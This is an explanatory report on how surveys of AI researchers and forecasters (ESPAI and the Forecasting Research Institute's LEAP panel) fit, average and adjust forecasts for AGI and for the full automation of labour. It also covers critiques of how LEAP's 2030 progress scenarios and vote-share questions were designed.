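Suppose a respondent gives an event a 10% chance of happening by year 3, 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 200. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* of about 29 fits the first two answers almost exactly. On this curve, the chance that the event still hasn't happened halves every 20 years. By year 200 it has halved ten times, to about 0.1%, whereas the respondent's answer implies 10%.

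How much that miss counts depends on the loss function, the measure of error that analysts use to choose the best curve. Earlier analyses of ESPAI used squared error, which adds up (p − q)² over the three points, where *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's. The miss at year 200 adds about 0.099², or 0.0098, the same as moving a 50% answer to 59.9%. But going from 50% to 59.9% is a modest change in probability, while going from 90% to 99.9% makes the remaining doubt about a hundred times smaller.

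Adamczewski prefers log loss, which adds up −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]. This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, and it rises steeply when the curve's probability, *q*, is close to 0 or 1 but the respondent's, *p*, is not. In the example, the miss at year 200 raises the log loss by 0.37 above its minimum, about 18 times as much as the miss in the middle, which raises it by 0.02.

The problem also occurred in the real data. When a gamma curve couldn't fit all three answers, minimising squared error tended to produce a curve that matched two of them and missed the third. In Adamczewski's examples, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. One person had given a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

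Fitting the curves differently hardly changes the combined forecast. Adamczewski tried log loss, other standard families of curves, and his own proprietary "flexible" curves that pass through all three points, and none had a dramatic effect. He doesn't fully understand why, but most of the original fits were acceptable, which may be enough to explain it. The original curves represent some individuals' forecasts poorly, but the choice of curve isn't the reason for the gap between 2047 and 2116.

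### Averaging the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, the analysts have to merge them. Grace and colleagues take the mean probability in each year. The median is an obvious alternative, and three invented respondents show how the two differ:

| By year | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 85% | 10% | 1% | 32% | 10% |
| 2060 | 97% | 50% | 5% | 51% | 50% |
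| 2100 | 99% | 95% | 15% | 70% | 95% |

The mean and the median both reach 50% at about 2060. Before then, the optimist pulls the mean above the median, and afterwards the sceptic pulls it below. The median always matches the moderate's forecast, so it would stay the same if the optimist's figure for 2040 fell from 85% to 11%. The median curve is therefore steeper and looks more confident. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations.

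The pattern is extreme for FAOL because opinion is so polarised. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there are two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average of around 50% matches almost nobody's forecast. Answers about HLMI also vary widely, but they don't split into two clusters in any year.

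The mean curve for FAOL also rises very slowly. In Adamczewski's version it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. His 50% date is six years earlier than the paper's 2116, although he lists the same method of fitting gamma curves by squared error and taking the mean of the probabilities. He wrote his code from scratch and doesn't explain the difference. For HLMI he gets 2047, as the paper does.

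Some statisticians would combine the forecasts through their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 1% is 1 to 99 and 10% is 1 to 9. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts:

- For 1% and 10%, the product of the odds is 1/891. Its square root is about 1/30, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%.
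- For 0.1% and 10%, the product is 1/8,991. Its square root is about 1/95, or a probability of 1.0%. The ordinary mean is 5.05%.

One forecaster has become ten times more doubtful, yet the ordinary mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by two-thirds. The geometric mean's sensitivity is an advantage if people who say 0.1% have good reasons, and a drawback if they are just overconfident.

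The method fails on ESPAI's data because in nearly every year some of the curves are practically at 0% or 100%. A forecast of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one makes the whole product zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Analysts can avoid this by capping extreme values, but the result then depends heavily on where they set the cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like a geometric mean of odds with forecasts capped at 10% and 90%. He considers those odd limits, given that the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

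Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works even worse. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean of the raw answers for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. Three answers of "never" among roughly 390 people would be enough to produce a mean that size. The median avoids this problem and gives the same result for years as for probabilities. If half of the respondents give at least a 20% chance by 2048, the same half reach 20% in 2048 or earlier.

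### A combined date of 2073

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He pools the answers, gives the two questions equal weight by resampling the smaller FAOL group, fits his flexible curves and takes the median. He estimates a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

He is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, though they barely change the numbers, and moderately confident about combining the two questions. His confidence in using the median is "very low", although that choice has a large effect on the result. He chose it only because it gives the same answer for years and probabilities, and he describes the mean as a reasonable option. The 55 years between a 20% chance in 2048 and an 80% chance in 2103 are therefore not a firm measure of how uncertain researchers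 are. With the mean, going from 20% to 80% takes 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL.

He is most confident that a summary should show how much respondents differ. The middle half of their answers ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Earlier charts showed a sample of individual curves and a narrow band around the average. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

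Combining the HLMI and FAOL questions is reasonable if respondents understood them as the same event. If they took "task" to mean something small and well defined, 2073 is an average of dates for two different things. Adamczewski replies that the published dates already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, so anyone who objects to combining questions on principle should also object to 2047. The critics may be inconsistent, but the two framings are different ways of asking about the same event, while respondents may have seen HLMI and FAOL as different events.

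He also favors publishing one estimate because readers tend to pick one of the two dates anyway. Among the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, he found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

The former AI Impacts employee is more sceptical. The definition of HLMI is closer to the usual definitions of AGI, but if respondents had narrow tasks in mind, FAOL may be the better guide to what they think about AGI. Half of the respondents answered no questions about anything more than 50 years away, so the former employee would round 2116 to "maybe never". On this view, the survey doesn't show whether the typical AI researcher expects AGI within a few decades or doubts that anyone will ever build it.

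## The repeated expert panel and its date for AGI

ESPAI's organisers send each round to a new list of authors, so they can seldom tell whether researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have replied. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to survey them monthly for at least three years. In spring 2026 the panel answered a question about AGI that specified how good the system must be, what it may cost and who decides that it exists.

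### Who is on the panel

ESPAI invites everyone who has recently published at certain venues. LEAP's organisers instead looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up lists for four groups.

| Group | How people got onto the list | People listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Highly cited work, or top-rated papers at leading AI conferences | 719 | 61 | 8% |
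| Economics | Highly cited work on AI and technology, a seat on the US Economic Experts Panel, or attendance at a conference on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | Work on a leading AI model, or a job at a well-funded AI company | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | A research post at an institution prominent in AI policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

These 280 people make up most of the 339 experts on the panel in November 2025. The organisers also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others, which added 172 names. The other 59 members presumably came from these two sources.

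About 7% of the people on the four lists took part, half of ESPAI's response rate in 2023. But ESPAI required only 16 minutes, while LEAP requires an answer every month for years. The low share from industry matters more, because people who build the leading models may know things about them that outsiders don't. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the panel matches the original lists on observable traits, and report that this doesn't change their main conclusions. As with ESPAI, weighting can't correct for differences of opinion that are unrelated to those traits.

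The organisers invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 58 superforecasters, 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public. More than a third of the experts were research staff at policy think tanks, and fewer than half were computer scientists or industry professionals. LEAP's "median expert" is therefore not a typical AI researcher, although Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four groups of experts.

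### Monthly waves, written reasons and pay

Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme, such as AI in science, robotics or the economy. For questions about quantities, panelists usually give their median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their answers in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts and superforecasters together wrote over 600,000 words of explanation, which the organisers use to work out why forecasts differ.

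The organisers define in advance what will count as the event in each question, and they apply those definitions strictly. In Wave 9, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

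Clear rules also let the organisers pay panelists for accuracy. They use proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting her real belief. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if she reports 90%. By contrast, ESPAI respondents receive the same payment however careful their answers are.

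Even so, some questions had flaws. The organisers dropped one about AI in school lessons because many panelists had misunderstood it. Another was about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. The organisers gave panelists a current figure of 2%, taken from an economics paper whose later version implied about 4%. Panelists who started from the lower figure may have given lower forecasts.

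Paying forecasters for accuracy can't encourage careful forecasts about 2050 in the same way, because nobody will know the outcome in time. LEAP therefore includes questions that close within months, and the organisers want to see whether the people who do best on those differ from the other panelists in their views about later decades.

### Asking the same people again

If two separate surveys give different averages, opinions may have changed, or the second survey may have reached more optimists. A panel can rule out the second explanation by comparing only the people who answered both times. Before LEAP, the main such comparison for AGI-like dates was by Zhang and colleagues, with 49 matched respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated questions may also help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond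 best to new evidence.

Members of a panel can influence one another, however. LEAP publishes its results, so panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's before they answer again. Some may drift towards the published median, even though LEAP doesn't aim for consensus. The Delphi method does, and gives experts anonymous feedback over several rounds to bring them closer to agreement.

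The Forecasting Research Institute reported the first repeated question in the same announcement as the AGI date. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, panelists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, so someone who gave 50% each to levels 8 and 9 had an expected level of 8.5.

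| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. Of those 264, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11% (about 29) fell by that much. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five. The evidence for a real shift therefore comes from the many smaller moves, and it is stronger for the superforecasters, whose average rose twice as much. The level they most often thought most likely rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

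The experts' views also became more concentrated, with the share who thought level 8 was most likely rising from 38% to 53%. In 2026, experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, so they still thought AI would more likely than not have no more effect by 2040 than electricity has had.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a change in how much impact the panel expects AI to have, though its title refers to timelines. A panelist can raise her estimate of AI's impact without changing her date for AGI. The announcement gives no earlier AGI date to compare with the one the panel gave in 2026.

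### What would count as AGI

To count as AGI under the panel's question, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that met this standard on 99% of the tasks in accounting but only 85% in diplomacy would fail. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if professionals later improve with AI's help.

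The system must also be commercially available, which excludes models that a laboratory has not released. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. If a lawyer's work costs $100 an hour, a system that costs $500 for the same work still qualifies, although few firms would have reason to switch. ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, and it covers physical tasks as well. LEAP's AGI is easier to reach because it allows higher costs and leaves out physical tasks, but harder because the system must outperform about nine in ten professionals and be on sale.

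Nobody could test a system in every occupation, so AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. Panelists were therefore forecasting their colleagues' opinion as well as the technology. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 60% chance that a qualifying system will exist by 2045, and a 75% chance that, if it does, most of the panel will have recognized it as AGI by then. Her forecast for 2045 should be 45%, ignoring the chance that the panel agrees before such a system exists.

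Some panelists probably ignored this step and just said when they expected AGI. The blogger titotal raised a similar problem with an earlier LEAP question in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. That question asked what percentage of panelists would one day say that AI progress had been rapid, but the institute's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Titotal argues that these are different quantities and that respondents probably also misread the long, complicated question. The institute corrected the report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question does ask for the probability of a yes-or-no event, but that event is still the result of a vote.

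The definition is also a little uncertain, because the announcement of the AGI results contains two. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This compares AI with the best human rather than the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. Panelists probably saw the detailed definition, since the Forecasting Research Institute presents the 80% figure below as an answer to it, but the announcement doesn't reproduce the questionnaire.

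The institute's summaries have caused confusion before. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the Wave 5 announcement left out nuance from the full report and gave a very different account. Good Judgment has a stake in that dispute, which was about when AI will forecast better than superforecasters.

### The panel's date, with and without the condition

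Panelists first gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047, three years earlier, although superforecasters had tended to expect slightly less progress than experts in the first three waves.

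The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or does so only after 2100. To put that chance back in, each conditional probability has to be multiplied by 0.8:

| Year | Chance by then, assuming agreement before 2100 | Chance by then, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. The true curve probably flattens as it rises, which would make the date a year or so earlier.

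The upper quartile moves much further, to about 2091. An unconditional chance of 75% requires a conditional chance of 93.75%, and a straight line from 2065 to 2100 reaches that level in about that year. The estimate is crude because the line spans 35 years, but it shows how much of the later uncertainty the conditional forecast leaves out.

The 2057 date is only an illustration, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, an 80% and a 45% chance of arriving before 2100, and their conditional dates are 2035, 2050 and 2080. The medians are 80% and 2050 however those answers are paired:

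- If the 95% goes with 2035, the 80% with 2050 and the 45% with 2080, the first panelist's unconditional median is soon after 2035 and the second's is about 2057, given the spread in the table. The third has none before 2100, because she thinks AGI is less likely than not by then. The middle date of the three is 2057.
- If the 95% goes with 2050, the 80% with 2080 and the 45% with 2035, the three unconditional medians are soon after 2050, some time after 2080 and none before 2100. The middle date is now after 2080.

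The institute could avoid the problem by combining each panelist's own two answers before taking the median.

The adjustment also matters for comparisons with ESPAI, whose dates don't have that condition. In December 2024, AI researchers' combined forecasts were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, and the adjusted date of about 2057 is a fairer comparison than 2050. Both 2050 and 2057 are far later than the 2026–2029 dates by which, as Murphy and colleagues note, heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI. LEAP's median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

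Panelists also said what they thought would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the announcement doesn't include those answers, so it doesn't show whether those who gave late dates doubted the technology or expected something else to delay AGI.

### The waves after the AGI question

The institute's announcements of the next two waves contain no new date for AGI. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mostly reports forecasts that assume a particular speed of progress.

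Wave 9, on major risks, used the same two-step format as the AGI question. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives a 31% chance by 2035, with the same caution about mixing different people's answers.

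## How the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 were written

In Waves 9 and 10, LEAP's panelists made many of their forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. The institute had defined slow, moderate and rapid progress in LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, with a short description of what AI can do at the end of 2030 in each scenario. Karger and colleagues reused these descriptions when they surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

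Giving respondents the same description of each scenario narrows down what they disagree about. If a survey only mentioned "fast AI progress", one economist might picture better chatbots and another factories without workers. Their growth forecasts would then differ even if they agreed on how technology affects an economy.

### Three levels of ability

The descriptions cover five abilities: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Agency here means roughly the ability to carry out a multi-step job for someone.

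| Kind of work | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but rarely a workable new answer to a hard problem | Quick improvements to solar cells or fusion-reactor parts, in automated labs with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months, with results such as tailor-made cancer cures |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better than AI |
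| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside human staff | Could replace nearly all the staff | No human agent can do better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Delegated office work | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour, done as well as a competent assistant would | Projects lasting several days, including suppliers, budgets and setbacks | Running a publishing company or film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
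| Driving | Better than in 2025, but not yet everywhere a person can drive | Any road and conditions that a skilled driver can manage | 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Do the same in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing if need be |

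The steps between scenarios are uneven. In software, AI can handle half of 8-hour jobs in the slow scenario and almost all five-day jobs in the moderate one. The rapid scenario gives no job length and instead compares AI with the best human freelancers. An AI that could do nearly all one-day jobs but only a third of five-day jobs would fall between slow and moderate, and it is unclear from the text which is closer.

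Some levels would also be much easier to check than others. Researchers could give an AI system a sample of real freelance jobs and count how many it completed, but whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer is a matter of taste. A car that is 99.9% safer than human drivers would have one accident for every thousand of theirs over the same distance, so a fleet would have to drive a very long way before anyone could confirm the figure.

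The rapid scenario describes AI that goes well beyond the level of a good professional. In one passage, a single AI agent writes a prize-worthy novel, turns it into a film, negotiates the contracts for both and launches the marketing. LEAP set a lower standard for AGI, so AGI could exist in a world that falls short of the rapid scenario.

### Capability, price and reliability

All three scenarios describe what AI could do, not how widely it is used. Karger and colleagues wanted to ask about AI's abilities and its economic effects separately, and a scenario that included widespread use would have already assumed some of those effects. But this means the panel may have to judge abilities in 2030 that nobody has used. In the moderate scenario, for example, a company could replace nearly all its customer service staff with AI if its customers didn't object in principle. If no company had tried,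 the panel would have to guess whether one could.

An AI ability counts only if its computing cost does not exceed the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Read literally, this rule sets a lower limit the faster the AI works. Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour needs 40 hours for a job, so the work costs $4,000. If an AI system finishes it in two hours, its computing cost can be at most two hours' salary, or $200, although an employer would save money at any price below $4,000. Most respondents probably took the rule to mean that AI should cost no more than a person, which is how Karger and colleagues summarise it.

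Even on that looser reading, the limit is one-fifth of the limit in LEAP's AGI question. But it covers only computing costs, so a household robot could qualify no matter how much its body cost.

AI must also be about as reliable as the people who do the work professionally, so a system that plans a good holiday once in ten attempts doesn't qualify. But the instructions describe reliability as "context-dependent" and give no numerical threshold. The standard also can't fully apply to the robots in the slow scenario, because they need occasional human guidance.

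Karger and colleagues were more exact in a separate question about household robots. They asked for the probability that, at the end of 2030, the median member of an expert panel would agree that people could buy a robot that does at least four of five chores: dishes, laundry, unloading groceries, basic cooking and vacuuming. The same robot had to do all four as well as the median person and succeed more than 99% of the time. This definition leaves much less room for dispute, but defining every ability this way would require dozens of survey questions.

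### One label for five abilities

The scenarios describe only three of the 243 (3⁵) possible combinations of five abilities, each at one of three levels. Karger and colleagues knew progress might be uneven, so they told respondents to pick the scenario that fitted best overall. Without that rule, almost any real outcome would match none of the scenarios.

The rule doesn't settle how much each ability counts. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI has reached the rapid level in software and office work and the moderate level in research and writing, while robots are still at the slow level. Treat software as problem-solving, office work as agency and writing as creativity, and score slow as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3. Three panelists who agree on all these facts could still choose different scenarios:

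- One who weights the five abilities equally gets an average of 2.2, which is closest to moderate.
- One who gives software 60% of the weight and splits the rest equally gets 2.6, which is closest to rapid.
- One who gives robots 70% of the weight and splits the rest equally gets 1.45, which is closest to slow.

If research and writing had also reached the rapid level, the equally weighted average of the five abilities would be 2.6. The panel could then call progress rapid even though no robot could clean up in an unfamiliar kitchen. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points among the five abilities by economic importance, but the imagined panel of 2030 is not told to use those weights.

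Bundling also affects forecasts that assume one of the scenarios. In Wave 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million after slow progress. Medical research matters far more to that forecast than robots do. Robots may matter a great deal to economic growth, so two economists who both assume "rapid progress" may be imagining different futures if one includes the robots and the other thinks only of software.

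Under the closest-match rule, each label also covers more than its description. On the scale from 1 to 3, everything above 2.5 counts as rapid, including many scenarios in which AI never writes a prize-worthy novel. Everything below 1.5 counts as slow, including a scenario in which AI stops improving altogether. Respondents had no "none of these" option, so someone who expected AI to stagnate had to assign that possibility to the slow scenario.

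### Is the slow scenario slow?

In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard criticized this part of the design in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and that presenting it as the minimum would lead respondents to expect more progress. Bouchard thought the lowest scenario should have described little or no improvement in AI. In a later comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow level by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000.

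Bouchard's main evidence was that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, more than a year after the scenario's deadline. However, the slow scenario requires only that robots make coffee and wash dishes in some homes, with human help, and Bouchard acknowledged that the Metaculus question had many extra conditions. The objection is weaker still for software. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that by May 2026, METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person about three hours. A chance below 1 in 1,000 was hard to defend for that part of the scenario.

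The worry about anchoring doesn't depend on how fast AI has improved. People often adjust their answers towards a starting point they are given, and only a test with different sets of scenarios could show how much that happened here. Bouchard pointed to a 2023 survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. One of the LEAP researchers replied that this was mainly a problem with measuring very small probabilities. The distinction is fair, since nobody thinks the slow scenario is a one-in-a-million event, but a smaller effect is still possible.

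The same researcher defended the three scenarios as a compromise. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers more careless, and other LEAP questions, such as the one using the Technological Richter Scale, covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had also made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow level in 2025. Respondents evidently disagreed about AI's current abilities as well as its future progress, and the scenario question can't separate the two. Karger and colleagues included a short quiz on current AI in their survey, with questions such as how long a software task AI could complete in August 2025 (the correct answer was "a few hours"). Analysts could use the results to check whether people who misjudge current AI also give different forecasts for 2030.

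### A share of the vote is not a probability

Bouchard's other objection concerned a question in LEAP's first wave, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. As with the AGI question, a future panel's answers will settle it, rather than a direct measurement. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow. The institute at first reported these figures as probabilities, without mentioning that they referred to the closest match.

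Bouchard compared this to an election, where a candidate's forecast share of the vote differs from their chance of winning. If Joe Biden was forecast to win 55% of the national vote in 2020 and his lead was steady, his chance of becoming president could have been 90%.

Two panelists could both answer "23%" for rapid while holding very different beliefs. One might be certain that 28% of the panel will choose slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid, and therefore that rapid won't be the most common choice. The other might think there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose rapid and a 77% chance that none will, which gives rapid a 23% chance of being the most common choice.

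Titotal added that the panel could also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. In titotal's example, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. To work out the expected share of votes, suppose also that she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't.

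| What she is estimating | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that progress is rapid | Her own belief | 23% |
| The chance that rapid is the panel's most common choice | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% | 36% |
| The expected share of panelists who choose rapid | 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% | 35% |

Even the best answer to the question about shares depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards her for giving the average of the possible shares, 35%. If LEAP used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, her best answer would be the median, 20%, because she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be exactly 20%.

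Hardly anyone would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey, especially after reading three and a half pages of scenarios with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question. The 23% therefore probably combines some people's probabilities of rapid progress with other people's predictions of votes, in unknown proportions.

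The institute's original wording would have been right if the panel were always unanimous and correct. The share choosing rapid would then be 100% whenever progress was rapid and zero otherwise, so a forecaster's expected share would equal her probability of rapid progress. Real panels disagree, which tends to pull expected shares towards the middle. If most respondents took the question literally, 23% was probably higher than their actual probability of rapid progress.

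The institute asked about votes because the organisers can count them and pay panelists for predicting them accurately, whereas nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that such a question can get useful information from a stubborn panelist, since someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened might still predict his colleagues' answers fairly well.

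Titotal replied that a single answer can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and gives rapid progress a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random. Titotal suggested asking for three estimates: the probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will recognise rapid progress if it happens. The first would show what respondents believe will happen, which is what most readers care about, and the organisers could score the other two. Answering all three would take respondents longer.

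The institute had corrected its text by 2 December 2025. Karger said the mistake had little effect on the LEAP report's five main findings, each of which had other support. Titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but noted that readers were especially likely to quote this question because only a few of the 18 were about AI progress in general.

### The answers to a better question

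Karger and colleagues launched their survey in October 2025, before this dispute. They instead asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy researchers at the end of 2030, and to give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. They told respondents to allow for uncertainty about AI's abilities and for disagreement among the experts.

The answers are real probabilities, but they are probabilities of how a panel will vote, not of rapid progress itself. The most common choice also doesn't need a majority. In the case of fast software and slow robots, the panel might split 38% for rapid, 36% for moderate and 26% for slow, so rapid would win even though 62% chose something else.

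| Group | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

On average, every group gave the rapid scenario the lowest probability, and only superforecasters rated slow above moderate. Economists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. Individual answers varied far more than the group averages. Among AI experts, who came from both industry and policy, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

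Before answering, respondents read that an earlier panel of 361 experts had given average figures of 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. These were preliminary results from LEAP's question about shares of votes, so they could have anchored respondents' answers even though they measured something else. The economists' average for moderate is within one percentage point of the earlier figure, but all four groups gave rapid a lower figure than the earlier panel and slow a higher one, so they did not simply copy the panel. If the earlier figures did pull answers toward them, respondents would probably have given rapid even less without them. Karger and colleagues report no comparison with people who hadn't seen the figures, which would be needed to measure the effect.

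LEAP's own panelists answered a shortened version of the economists' survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Karger and colleagues compare the median answers, which need not add up to 100%:

| Group | Slow, economists' survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economists' survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
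| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

The median economist on LEAP thus gave the rapid scenario twice the probability that the median economist in the other survey did. LEAP's computer scientists gave the rapid scenario 15% and the slow scenario 25%, but the other survey had no corresponding group. The medians for the moderate scenario were much closer, at about 50% across all experts in each survey.

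Karger and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from who took part or from timing, since many people in their survey answered months before LEAP's panelists did. LEAP's panelists may also have remembered the earlier results. As a group, LEAP's experts gave medians of 20% for rapid and 24% for slow, close to the average shares of 23% and 28% that the institute had published in November. Their answers were also less spread out, with the middle half giving slow between 11.5% and 30.9%, compared with 18% to 60% in the economists' survey. It is therefore risky to read the higher figures as a sudden rise in optimism, though none of this proves that the panelists anchored on the published shares.

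A probability for 2030 also doesn't cover later years. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance by then may expect it in 2032 or not at all. LEAP's panelists estimated in Wave 8 when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the institute's announcement doesn't include those dates. The panel's AGI dates can't be used instead, because the rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home, and AGI doesn't require them.

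## What economists expect from rapid progress, and where they disagree

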